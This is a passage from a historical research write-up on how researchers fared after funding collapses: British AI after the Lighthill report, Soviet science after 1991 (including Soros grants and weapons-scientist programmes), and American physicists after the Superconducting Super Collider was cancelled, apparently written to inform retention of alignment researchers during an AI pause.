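| Aaron Sloman, Sussex | Still at Sussex in the late 1970s | Not documented | University of Edinburgh |
| Yorick Wilks, Essex | Later a professor at Sheffield | Not documented | Archives of IT |

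Hinton is the clearest emigrant in the table, but it is doubtful that he left because of the Lighthill report. He worked on neural networks, which almost everyone at Edinburgh thought a waste of time, so he might have struggled to find a British post even without the report. He also returned from San Diego to a job in Cambridge before leaving again for Carnegie Mellon.

Harry Barrow and Pat Hayes, who had both worked at Edinburgh, also left later for jobs in the United States, though Bundy, Kowalski and Hinton do not explain why. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who began a well-known theorem-proving program at Edinburgh, moved to the United States too, but they were Texans going home. Kowalski, also American, left Edinburgh but stayed in Britain. He had been applying for jobs elsewhere since 1970 and does not mention Lighthill when he explains why he left.

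Longuet-Higgins had an unusual advantage because he held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988, so he could change university without having to find a new salary. Some of his younger colleagues had to look for one. Hinton remembers only one AI faculty job coming up around that time, which Barrow got and Isard did not. Hinton's memory may not be exact, since Bundy and Plotkin both became lecturers in the new department, but there were clearly very few posts.

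### What the shrinkage at Edinburgh consisted of

Bundy says the department began with six permanent staff and shrank to four as a direct result of the Lighthill report. The six were Meltzer (its first head), Burstall, Plotkin, Howe, Bundy and Robin Popplestone. By 1979 Meltzer had retired, and Burstall and Plotkin had moved to computer science at the same university. Those departures would have left three staff, not four, so the department must also have gained someone.

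None of the three who left the department had emigrated, and Burstall and Plotkin had only changed departments. The Lighthill report probably had its effect on hiring, because the department did not replace everyone it lost. British universities paid lecturers out of general funds, so a lecturer who lost a research grant still had a salary. The new department also started teaching undergraduates in 1974, which must have made it harder to close.

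The other researchers were much more vulnerable to the cuts. Most of the 40 or so people who had shared the computer were research fellows on temporary contracts or doctoral students, and few of them appear in any published history. Interviewers tend to choose people who became successful, which usually means people who stayed in research. If a dozen of the younger researchers gave up AI for good in 1975, these sources would probably not show it. Crevier could therefore be right that Edinburgh lost much of its research group, even though most of its permanent staff stayed.

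Industry offered few alternatives. Bundy says most British companies wanted results they could sell soon, while American firms such as IBM and Xerox took a longer view. Michie and Howe had founded a company in 1969 to sell POP-2, a programming language from Edinburgh, but development cost more than customers would pay. British AI researchers in the 1970s had little chance of getting the industry jobs open to AI researchers today, and more often moved to neighbouring university departments.

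Many of these moves were partly changes of label. Steedman, who worked on language and music with computers, took a job in psychology. Kowalski became a reader in the theory of computing at Imperial, although he had never wanted to be a computer scientist and had to teach subjects he had not studied. Hinton describes the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge as the kind of place one had to go to do AI. A count of AI researchers by job title would have shown these people leaving the field, even though at least some of them were continuing the same research.

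Some researchers also changed what they worked on. Salter, who had worked on the Freddy robots, turned to wave power. Howe lists automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation, but not robotics, as the department's main research in the decade after 1974. Popplestone and others continued to develop languages for programming robots, but the kind of work Lighthill liked least seems to have declined the most.

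### The American cuts

The United States was not an obvious refuge, because the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut its support for university AI in 1973 and 1974. Bundy traces cuts around the world to Lighthill, but Howe thinks the loss of confidence was smaller in the United States. DARPA also had its own reasons for the cuts. It had been disappointed by a speech-recognition project at Carnegie Mellon, and Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to stop paying for research without a direct military purpose.

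American AI was still large enough to have room for researchers with unusual approaches. Allen Newell, a founder of the field who worked at Carnegie Mellon, thought neural networks were nonsense. But according to Hinton, he thought it was good for the university to have one person working on them in case he was wrong. Edinburgh had only four permanent staff in the late 1970s and could hardly have hired anyone on that basis.

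### The Alvey programme and the people it needed

British funding for AI returned because of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan announced in 1981 to build highly parallel computers for AI. Britain declined an invitation to take part and in 1983 launched the Alvey programme, a collaboration between companies and universities on advanced computing. Its AI part was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to practical tasks, had also begun to prove useful and had made AI respectable again.

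The core of the old group was still at Edinburgh. Howe was running the department, and Bundy had been there throughout. The department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15 during the programme. Howe also set up an institute in 1983 to help companies use AI, and Austin Tate, who had been a doctoral student at Edinburgh when Hinton was there, took it over a year later. The institute eventually employed about 20 technical staff.

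Nobody has published a list of where the new academic staff came from, so it is unclear how many had left AI in the 1970s and come back. Many of the junior researchers were newly trained. In 1983 the department started a master's degree that produced 40 to 50 graduates a year, and many of the department's roughly 60 doctoral students came from that course. The department could train people quickly because a few experienced researchers had stayed to teach them.

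The robotics team had scattered more. Of the nine people Williams and colleagues name as builders of the Freddy robots, at least four had left the department by 1983: Michie was at the Turing Institute, Burstall in computer science, Salter in wave power and Barrow in the United States. Edinburgh formed a new robotics group with Alvey money, and the group returned to automatic assembly, which researchers had worked on with Freddy II a decade earlier.

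Researchers in Britain with the right expertise still could not count on funding. The Japanese had based their software plans on logic programming, the approach behind Prolog. Kowalski had helped to invent it, and Warren's Edinburgh version of Prolog strongly influenced the Japanese plan. Kowalski was the most senior academic in Britain working on logic programming, yet he had to fight for a share of the Alvey budget. More established professors preferred other approaches, and when the Alvey programme was being planned he was neither a professor nor a British citizen. He says competition for Alvey money set research groups across the country against one another and left his own department in turmoil. Meanwhile, Japanese institutions kept asking to send visitors to his group, and in 1990 Fujitsu began to fund a five-year logic programming project there.

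## Soviet and Russian scientists after state funding collapsed in 1991

Soviet scientists had much less protection than the British lecturers who lost their AI grants in the 1970s but kept their university salaries, because about 97% of the money for Soviet science, including scientists' pay, came from the central government. That budget disappeared when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The new Russian government had more pressing problems, and protests by researchers worried it far less than striking miners or discontented soldiers did.

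*Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) puts Russian spending on civilian science at 1.03% of national output in 1991, 0.54% in 1992 and 0.32% in 1999. Output was also shrinking, so spending fell by more than these percentages suggest. Over the decade, civilian science lost about two thirds of its total funding and four fifths of its federal funding. Military research, which had made up about three quarters of the research system, also lost support early on.

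Salaries are harder to trace, because prices rose rapidly and some institutes paid late or not at all. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, interviewed scientists in several former Soviet republics and heard of salaries as low as $7 a month. The average wage in Russia in 1993 was about $26 a month, and researchers' pay soon ranked tenth among eleven branches of the economy. Institute directors almost stopped buying equipment so they could keep paying their staff.

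Scientists became free to emigrate around the time their funding collapsed. Few had previously been able to travel outside the communist countries, and the authorities had opened their letters to foreign colleagues. Because the two changes coincided, it is impossible to know how many scientists would have emigrated after only one of them. Some of the best-known began leaving in the late 1980s, before the funding collapsed, so some scientists would probably have left even if funding had continued.

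### How many emigrated and how many left science

Estimates of how many researchers emigrated differ by a factor of about five. For 1993 to 1996, Dezhina and Graham found figures ranging from 7,000 to between 30,000 and 40,000, including people on long contracts abroad. The Russian science ministry counted only permanent emigrants, about 2,000 a year from 1991 to 1996. Much of the disagreement could come from whether the estimates include people on contracts. In 1997 and 1998, about 1,000 researchers a year left for good, while another 4,000 to 5,000 a year were working abroad on contracts.

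Far more researchers left science but stayed in Russia than emigrated. By 1999 Russian research organisations employed 45% as many people as in 1990. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for each scientist who emigrated, ten others took work outside science in Russia. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Between 1992 and 1996 research staff fell by 28% of the 1990 level. If Russia had started with a million of the Soviet Union's 1.7 million researchers, and they left at the same rate as other staff, it lost about 280,000 of them. That is 7 for every emigrant on the highest estimate of emigration, and 40 on the lowest. Some of the 280,000 will have retired rather than changed career.

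Official staff numbers also included many people who had stopped doing research. Some directors let scientists who earned their living elsewhere stay on the books as "ghost members". By 1993 the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the country's basic research, had officially lost only 6.5% of its researchers, compared with 31% in industrial research and 35% in universities. Its real loss was probably larger. Dezhina and Graham mention an anecdotal estimate that only about a tenth of Russian researchers were working full time in science.

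Many emigrants gave up research as well. About 70% of those who left in the earliest years continued in research abroad, but only 20% to 40% of those who left in 1992 and 1993 did. If the ten-to-one estimate is right, 100 of every 1,100 researchers who left Russian science in those two years emigrated, and only 20 to 40 of the 1,100 continued doing research anywhere.

### Which scientists went abroad

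The people who emigrated changed as the decade went on. Dezhina and Graham describe four overlapping waves:

| Period | Typical emigrants | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Internationally known scientists, and people emigrating on ethnic grounds | Germany and Israel took about 80%, though many later moved to the United States |
| 1992–1993 | Men aged 31 to 45 with doctorates, often theorists; more than half were physicists or mathematicians and about 30% biologists | The peak of emigration |
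| 1994–1998 | Biologists, computer scientists, programmers and graduate students | Foreign demand for physicists, mathematicians and chemists had fallen |
| From 1999 | Young researchers who had just finished a Russian thesis | More people moved back and forth |

Foreign demand clearly mattered, since physicists' pay in Russia was still unattractive in 1994. Arrivals in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s and continued for several years, according to *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2014).

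Ganguli, in *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, studied more than 15,000 Russian scientists who were publishing in the top Soviet journals just before the collapse. Those who emigrated were younger and more productive than those who stayed, and more likely to be men. The loss of younger people also shows in staff figures, with the share of Russian researchers in their thirties falling from 24% in 1994 to 18% in 1998.

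### Soviet mathematicians and the Americans they joined

Mathematics has the most detailed records. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, the economists Borjas and Doran used an American Mathematical Society database that distinguishes authors who share a name, and linked it to citation records and a register of doctorates and advisers. Of 12,224 mathematicians active in the Soviet Union before the collapse, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

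The emigrants were about 9% of Soviet mathematicians, but the averages Borjas and Doran give imply that they had written about 15% of the group's papers between 1978 and 1991 and received about 30% of the citations. Both shares are rough. Citation records were missing for most Soviet papers, and moving abroad may have made the emigrants' older work better known. Borjas and Doran also counted people as emigrants only if they published after 1992, so a mathematician who moved to Israel and became a programmer counts as having stayed.

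Among those who stayed, the typical mathematician published five papers between 1978 and 1991 but only one between 1992 and 2008. Much of the drop probably came from age and retirement, since the typical American mathematician of the same generation also fell from three papers to one.

The emigrants' arrival also let researchers study what happens to a field that takes in displaced specialists. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked apart for decades and specialised in different things. In the 1980s Soviet authors wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Americans who worked on integral equations therefore gained many new colleagues and rivals after 1992, while statisticians gained few. Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier work matched the Soviet pattern, then used a form of difference-in-differences to compare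 how output changed after 1992 at different degrees of overlap.

Americans whose fields overlapped more with Soviet research published less. The estimates imply that someone whose fields had matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would publish 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than someone with no overlap, when the average was 6.8. Few people came close to a perfect match, so the typical loss was much smaller. Those with high overlap were also more likely to stop publishing, especially if they had been publishing for less than ten years. Others moved to less productive universities, and *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that some moved to fields that had received fewer emigrants.

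The most likely reason is that the number of academic jobs barely changed. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians get American posts, and all of them refused. Between 1992 and 1999, established American mathematicians published about 600 fewer papers a year than expected from their earlier careers. The emigrants published about 370 a year in the United States, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Moving saved the emigrants' careers but did little to increase the amount of mathematics done in America.

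Americans learned from Soviet scientists. The share of their citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and they also cited older Soviet papers more. English translations of many Soviet journals had been available since 1949, so the increase seems to have come from personal contact. Persi Diaconis of Harvard took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems. Doctoral students with a Soviet adviser also later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students.

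### The $500 grants from George Soros's foundation

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. He called his new International Science Foundation a "Noah's ark" for the best of them, Physics Today reported. Its first programme gave scientists $500 each in cash, about a year's salary. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) reports more than 28,000 recipients, so the grants cost about $14 million in total.

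Soros wanted the money to arrive quickly, and the foundation paid it out within four months of announcing the programme. That left no time for expert review, so the board used simple criteria. Applicants needed three papers since 1988 in journals on an approved list. They also had to have earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and worked abroad for no more than three months that year. Finally, they had to declare that they would spend most of 1993 on research, though nobody checked afterwards whether they did.

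Grant recipients had published more than other scientists to begin with, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect of the grants. Ganguli avoided this problem by using the date from which the rule counted papers. For example, two physicists might each have published two qualifying papers in 1992 and one earlier paper, one physicist's in 1988 and the other's in 1987. The two were probably very similar, but only the one with the 1988 paper could get a grant, because papers from 1987 were too early to count.

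She found 543 scientists who had just qualified in this way and 386 who had just missed. The groups were similar in field, career length and earlier output, although a slightly larger share of those who qualified lived in Russia. Many who qualified never applied, and some who seemed to have missed the cutoff appear on the foundation's lists, probably because of errors in matching names. In her data, 26% of the scientists who just qualified received a grant, compared with 11% of those who just missed.

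Any effect therefore has to come from the extra 15% who received money. Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4% of those who had just qualified were still publishing, compared with 49.5% of those who had just missed. Dividing one difference by the other gives the effect on a person who received a grant only because of the rule:

(55.4 − 49.5) ÷ (26 − 11) ≈ 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

This approach is called a regression discontinuity design. Ganguli's full calculation also includes scientists further from the cutoff, to allow for gradual trends, and adjusts for career length. It gives an estimate of 41 points. As a check, she repeated the calculation with a threshold of four papers, which had no effect on eligibility, and found no jump in later publications.

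The table gives her main estimates. Those in brackets are too uncertain to rule out zero by the usual 5% standard.

| Outcome | Scientists who just missed | Effect of a grant | Outside Moscow | In Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +2.0 | (+1.7) |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | (+2.9) | (+3.6) | (+1.4) |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | (+8 points) | +38 points | (−54 points) |
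| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | (+62 points) | (−5 points) |
| Emigrated, among those still publishing | 10% | (−12 points) | (+4 points) | −32 points |

Ganguli estimates that Soros paid about $100 for each extra paper. The evidence that the grants kept people in science comes mainly from outside Moscow. Scientists there had fewer other jobs and funders to turn to, and $500 went further. If grants retain people mainly where the alternatives are poor, similar payments would do much less to retain AI researchers, who have far better alternatives.

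The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The 41-point estimate is based on a 6-point gap, which chance alone would produce in groups this small a little less than one time in ten. If the name matching missed some recipients among those who qualified, the true gap in who got money was wider than 15 points, and each grant had a smaller effect than estimated. A 32-point fall in emigration from Moscow is also hard to believe when only about 10% of comparable scientists had emigrated. Ganguli also followed the same people before and after 1993 and found a smaller effect on output. Qualifying for a grant raised publications by about 20% a year, though many who qualified never received one.

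The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists. Ganguli matched these leaders with similar grantees who had narrowly missed the extra money. The leaders published about 8% more but were also nearly 6 percentage points more likely to emigrate. She suggests that the money kept them productive enough for foreign employers to want them later. The result is mixed for a country trying to keep its scientists, though it may be good for science as a whole.

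Larger research grants followed, and American and European scientists helped choose the recipients. Webb reported in *Societies Aid in Large Scale Effort to Support Russian Science* that these grants would total $45 million to $50 million and fund 10% to 20% of proposals. In 1994 and 1995 the foundation's spending equalled about 13% of all Russian spending on basic research. Soros then cut the foundation back. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros had always meant it as a stop-gap, but that other donors had not followed with more permanent grants.

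Grantees became less hopeful about the foundation's effect on emigration. In a 1995 survey that Dezhina and Graham describe, almost a quarter of grantees thought its programmes prevented brain drain. By 1998 nearly all thought the programmes could at most delay it, because the grants were small and lasted two years at best.

### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian research

Western governments were especially worried that weapons scientists would go to work for hostile states. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* explains that falling salaries gave these scientists a reason to sell their knowledge just as they became free to leave. In 1992 a group of governments founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to work on civilian projects. The center was trying to move people out of their old specialism, unlike the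 US nuclear laboratories, which wanted to preserve their weapons expertise.

Conditions were still bad years later. The sociologist Valentin Tikhonov surveyed experts in five nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001), which warned that a significant share of them might sell their services. But Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities.

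About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated. Nobody knows how many went to countries that might want such weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Biopreparat institute, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy.

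Ball and Gerber surveyed Russian weapons scientists in 2002 and 2003 for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. Their results suggest that Western aid made scientists less likely to work for rogue states, but people may not answer such a question honestly, and those who sought Western grants may already have been friendlier to the West. The centre lasted much longer than Soros's foundation, and nearly twenty years passed before Russia signalled that it would withdraw. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links that decision to Russian scientists' declining political influence.

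### Return and ties from abroad

Very few emigrants had come back by 2001. Dezhina and Graham write of "isolated cases" and say that quite a few of those who returned went into science management or programming instead of basic research. They give no count, and the figures for permanent emigration do not subtract people who came home.

Scientists who emigrated more often kept ties with Russia than returned. Those from regional centres often stayed in touch with their old institutes and set up partnerships between the institutes and their new employers, sometimes by founding small companies. Emigrants from Moscow and St Petersburg did this less often. Joint projects with foreign partners came to make up more than a third of Russian basic research, though many of those partners had never worked in Russia.

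After years of decline, the number of researchers in Russia grew by 0.8% in 1999. Young people had not turned away from science as American engineering students did after Apollo. Between 1992 and 1999, the number of graduate students rose by 40% in physics and mathematics and by 80% in biology. But only about a quarter of graduate students had a chance to do research. In a programme that did offer research experience, about 65% of the students who had decided on a scientific career said they would prefer to pursue it abroad.

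## Physicists after the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled in 1993

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in October 1993. American particle physicists lost one very large project, but the universities and national laboratories that employed most of them stayed open, so the shock was much narrower than the one Soviet scientists suffered.

The collider would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas, and made them collide. Each beam would have had 20 times the energy of the beams at Fermilab, near Chicago, which then had the leading American accelerator. Physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted as part of their explanation of why other particles have mass.

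When the project ended, the federal government had spent $1.6 billion on it and Texas another $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). The estimated total cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to at least $11 billion.

Congress cancelled the collider mainly because of its rising cost, but there were other reasons. Kevles recounts in *Good-bye to the SSC* that voters had sent 113 new members to the House of Representatives in 1992 with a message to cut spending. Foreign governments were supposed to provide $1.7 billion, but by 1992 the only pledge was $50 million in goods from India. Physicists in other specialties testified against the project, which they thought was too expensive for what it would achieve. Thomas (2025), in *The Superconducting Super Collider*, a guide to interviews with the people involved,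 adds that many members of Congress lost interest once Texas had won the contest to host it.

### Who worked on the collider

About 2,100 people worked for the SSC laboratory, and nearly 2,000 of them received termination notices between Thanksgiving and Christmas 1993. Fewer than one in ten were physicists. Physics Today's 1994 article counted 150 high-energy (particle) physicists, while *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (Physics Today, 1995) gives 190 physicists with PhDs, so both figures may be right.

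The others were engineers, technicians, computer specialists and office staff, and nobody seems to have tracked what happened to them. Some had skills that many employers could use. Jeffrey Grossholz, a structural engineer interviewed for Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*, had built shopping malls and bridges before he came to Waxahachie in 1989.

Many physicists who had spent years on the SSC worked for universities and national laboratories, which kept paying them after the cancellation. They had often designed detectors, the huge instruments that record what happens in a collision. *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, a February 1994 student newspaper article by Hsu, reports that Harvard had three physicists, four engineers and a technical crew devoted to the project. The university lost about half a million dollars in funding. Most of its professors could return to other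 projects, but it laid off two of the engineers. Much the same had happened at Edinburgh after the Lighthill report.

Some physicists who kept their jobs changed what they studied. Anthony Mann, a professor at Tufts University, had worked full time on an SSC detector and was less than three weeks from mass-producing parts for it. He planned to move to research that did not need an accelerator, such as neutrino astrophysics, although Hsu reports that Mann recognised this research was less likely to lead to a breakthrough.

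Graduate students mainly lost job prospects. They also had to compete for posts with every physicist who left the SSC and stayed in the field. Few lost a thesis project, because the collider would not have produced data until long after most of them had finished.

### How many of the displaced physicists stayed in the field

The most detailed figures come from a Newsweek article published about 14 months after the cancellation. Begley, Shackelford and Rogers (1994), in *No Ph.D.s Need Apply*, reported that 28% of the physicists who had lost their jobs were still unemployed. Of those who had found work, 55% were in high-energy physics. The share of all the displaced physicists who were still working in the field was therefore

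(1 − 0.28) × 0.55 ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

The table applies the same percentages to both counts of the laboratory's physicists.

| Situation in late 1994 | Share | If there were 150 | If there were 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in high-energy physics | 40% | 59 | 75 |
| Working elsewhere | 32% | 49 | 62 |
| Unemployed | 28% | 42 | 53 |

An article in Science on 28 October 1994, cited by Physics Today, estimated that about half of the SSC's physicists had found work outside the field. This is close to Newsweek's 45% if it means half of those who had found jobs, but much higher than Newsweek's 32% if it means half of all the physicists. The Science and Newsweek articles appeared less than six weeks apart and may have used the same survey.

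The original survey is hard to trace. Newsweek doesn't say who carried it out or how many physicists replied. Apart from mentioning financial firms, it also doesn't say what the people outside high-energy physics were doing, so some may have moved to another branch of physics.

Late 1994 was also too early for a final count. Some physicists were still on the SSC's payroll, helping to close it, and the last of them left in June 1995. If everyone who had already found a job stayed in it, the final share in high-energy physics could have been between 40% (if none of the unemployed returned to the field) and 68% (if all of them did).

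Even so, 28% was far above the 1993 unemployment rates that Begley and colleagues gave for all American physicists (2.4%) and for new physics PhDs (12%). The rest of particle physics had survived, but it had few vacancies. John Peoples, the director of Fermilab, who also took charge of closing the SSC, said he would hire 18 of its physicists. A single permanent-track post at Amherst College had attracted more than 800 applications two years earlier.

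The shortage of jobs began before the cancellation. Kirby and Czujko wrote in *The Physics Job Market* in December 1993 that universities were producing far more physics PhDs than there were positions, and pointed to the recession and cuts in defence research. Openings had recovered by the 2000–01 academic year, when physics departments were recruiting for 510 tenured and tenure-track posts, according to Physics Today's *The Physics Job Market*. That was too late for most people who needed a job in 1994. The SSC physicists might have done much better if Congress had cancelled the project seven years later, even with the same skills and the same number of people out of work.

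### Three careers after the SSC

Seniority helped physicists find new posts. Fred Gilman, a theoretical physicist, had worked at Stanford for more than two decades before moving to Texas to run the SSC's physics research division. He stayed to help close the laboratory, and in July 1995 he took up a named chair at Carnegie Mellon University. A Carnegie Mellon profile says he decided not to simply go back to Stanford.

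George Yost had been a leader of GEM, one of the SSC's two main detector projects, but he had no similar post waiting for him. He helped manage the laboratory's library until his job ended in April 1995. That summer he was still hoping for a permanent job in physics. He had taught himself the programming language Visual Basic so that he could support himself with contract work if he could find any. He told Physics Today that Congress and Texas had "thrown away all the resources, including the most valuable resource, the people."

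Cas Milner worked at the SSC from 1990 to 1994 and lost all the equity in his Dallas house when he sold it. Academic jobs were slow to appear, so he went to Wall Street, according to the Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*. He later helped plan the clean-up of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, as he mentioned in a letter to Physics Today, *Issues that pushed the SSC’s demise* (Milner, 2017). A survey in 1995 would have counted him as lost to physics, but his later work makes it unclear how he should have been counted in 2017.

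### How many physicists the cancellation sent to Wall Street

According to a popular story, the cancellation drove physicists into finance, where their mathematics helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. The physicist Geoff Penington told this story in a tweet that started an online discussion, *Defund physics at your peril*. He compared the collider's estimated cost of $8 billion with the cost of the crisis, which he put at about $20 trillion.

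Blyth (2014), in *The legacy of the Superconducting Super Collider*, recalls that two of his Harvard roommates were doctoral students in theoretical physics when the project ended. They saw the academic job market collapsing and went to work for a New York investment bank, and their example led Blyth to leave academia for finance too. He calls the scientists and mathematicians who made this move in the early 1990s the "SSC generation". They built models for pricing derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate. But he admits that it is hard to prove a direct link between the cancellation, the growth of this kind of finance and the financial crisis.

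The roommates were students and had not lost jobs at the SSC. At most about 60 of the laboratory's physicists could have been working in finance at the end of 1994. By Newsweek's figures, between 49 and 62 of them had jobs outside high-energy physics at that time. Some of these jobs were at banks, pension funds and brokerages, but Newsweek does not say how many.

Physics Today illustrated the move to finance with Jim Dunlea, who had worked on the collider's GEM detector but was not employed by its laboratory. He was a research associate at the University of Rochester and travelled to Texas every two weeks. After the cancellation he saw little future in high-energy physics, but he had trouble explaining to employers what he could do. He eventually joined a small consulting firm whose president had been a physicist, and it placed him at Fidelity Investments in Boston. The firm specialised in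 information systems, so he probably did computing work there rather than pricing derivatives.

Banks had also begun hiring physicists by 1985, eight years before Congress cancelled the SSC. Emanuel Derman gave up particle physics in 1980 and joined Goldman Sachs in November 1985, according to Physics World's *The great escape to Wall Street*. In an interview for TradingMarkets' *Quants on Wall Street*, he said that academic jobs had been very scarce since the early 1970s and that Goldman was just starting to recruit physicists when he arrived.

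The cancellation probably had more effect on people about to look for their first permanent job. In an April 1994 student newspaper article, The Harvard Crimson's *Rocket Scientists Take Skills to Wall*, an undergraduate physicist blamed the move into business on a dismal job market, made worse by the loss of the SSC. Other people had several reasons for leaving physics. Mark Mueller had finished his doctorate in 1984 and held three temporary research posts. According to MIT Physics' *Donor Profile*, he had sat in on business school classes and was already moving towards finance around the time of the cancellation.

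Companies outside finance also wanted these physicists. Jorge Lopez, a theorist who had looked forward to using the collider, explained string theory to a Shell Oil representative at his first industry interview and received an offer the same day. Kunz tells his story in *A fearlessly creative workforce*, but warns that there are many such anecdotes about former particle physicists and few statistics. The Department of Energy only began surveying where they went in 1995, so nobody can compare the years before and after the cancellation. Most people who train in the field leave it even in normal times. Kunz cites a report, based on a 2007 survey, which found that fewer than 10% of students starting graduate school in particle physics could expect a tenured academic post in a related field.

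The cancellation may have led a few dozen of the SSC's physicists, and an unknown number of discouraged students, to go into finance. Many of those students would probably have gone anyway, because academic jobs were scarce and banks were hiring.

### The proposal to keep 100 key people

Texas officials asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, what to do with the half-built site. In January 1994 a panel of the council recommended a way to save part of the workforce. Its chairman, Robert White, wrote that the most urgent problem was the loss of the "most rapidly wasting asset", the skilled people who were already leaving for other jobs. AIP's *National Research Council Panel Makes Recommendations Regarding SSC* (1994) summarises his letter.

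The panel wanted to keep about 100 scientists and engineers, with supporting staff, for $20 million to $30 million a year. This would have been retention funding, which pays specialists to keep working while their normal funding is gone. It comes to $200,000 to $300,000 a year for each scientist or engineer, including support. A year of the scheme would have cost 3% to 5% of the $640 million Congress had set aside to close the project.

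The SSC had a powerful computer centre and facilities for testing and cooling superconducting magnets, which carry large currents without losing energy. White argued that other research projects might want to use all of this, but only if people with tacit knowledge of how it worked were still there. The 100 would look after the equipment and work out in detail what it could do. It could play a role in building the next European collider, or become part of a centre for research and science education in Texas. Physics Today reported that the panel also saw the facilities as a possible bargaining chip in negotiations over American participation in the European collider. The panel had spent only one full day touring the site and hearing presentations, and had little information about costs, but it was sure that the decision had to come within a few months.

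The termination notices had gone out before the panel gave its advice. Nobody seems to have funded the group as the panel proposed. Some of the people who stayed were there to shut things down. John McGill, an accelerator physicist, spent his last year closing the computing department and keeping the business systems running until the site no longer needed them.

Efforts to find a new use for the site also failed. The Department of Energy received 30 or 40 ideas and reviewed nine proposals in the autumn of 1994, but there was no money to carry them out. The last serious hope was a proton-beam cancer treatment centre, for which officials had reserved $65 million of the closing budget. White's panel had already thought medical use of the accelerator a remote possibility. In May 1995 the Texas legislature refused to pay the centre's running costs and ordered the sale of the state's property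 at the site. The last physicist left the following month. The department then donated about $2 million worth of equipment, mostly furniture, office equipment and portable buildings, to a Texas education programme.

The Soros foundation's grants had gone to scientists who still had their own institutes and research to continue, whereas the 100 people in Texas would first have had to find a purpose for their workplace. That may be why even a fairly cheap proposal found no backer. In an AI pause, funding to retain alignment researchers might be easier to justify if they already had useful work that the pause allowed.

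### Working on the Large Hadron Collider from the United States

When the SSC was cancelled, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would have about 40% of the SSC's power. The Scientist's *Notebook* reported in late 1993 that American physicists already saw the LHC as the most likely place to continue their work. As many as 20% of the physicists working at CERN were already American, according to Physics Today.

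Joining the LHC still took time. The Europeans had already decided who would do much of the work, and a Harvard physicist told Hsu that the Europeans would expect about $400 million from the United States. In December 1997 the US government agreed to contribute $531 million, with $200 million for the accelerator and $331 million for the detectors. By the time the LHC started in 2008, more than 1,700 people from American universities and laboratories had worked on it.

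*Murdock (Gil) Gilchriese* (Zierler, 2021), a historian's interview with Gilchriese, gives the best account of how one group moved from the SSC to the LHC. Gilchriese had given up a tenured post at Cornell to work on the SSC, and for a time headed its research division. He found the new laboratory chaotic and moved in 1990 to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where he managed the design of another SSC detector. He and his colleagues therefore still had jobs when Congress cancelled the collider. Their leader, George Trilling, decided to retire, and Gilchriese took over. Over a year or more, the group switched to ATLAS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors.

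Much of what the SSC physicists had learned was still useful. The SSC and the LHC both needed detectors that could survive intense radiation and record huge numbers of collisions, and the Americans had spent more money on the problem than the Europeans. Gilchriese says that the ideas behind the SSC detector all went into ATLAS or its rival, CMS. He helped to develop the SSC detector, so he may overstate its influence, but a good deal of expertise clearly survived the cancellation. The people who had it were still working together and had another collider to build detectors for.

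Most of these physicists did not emigrate. Gilchriese's group made parts in Berkeley, shipped them to CERN and travelled there to install them. Ryszard Stroynowski had moved from California to Southern Methodist University in Dallas in 1991 because of the SSC. He stayed after the cancellation because he did not want to abandon the researchers and students he had brought there. He managed the design and construction of a major part of ATLAS, and was still in Dallas when CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. The Dallas Observer reported that Kaushik De stayed at the University of Texas at Arlington, one of five American sites that processed LHC data. A count based on publications would correctly record that they had stayed in the country.

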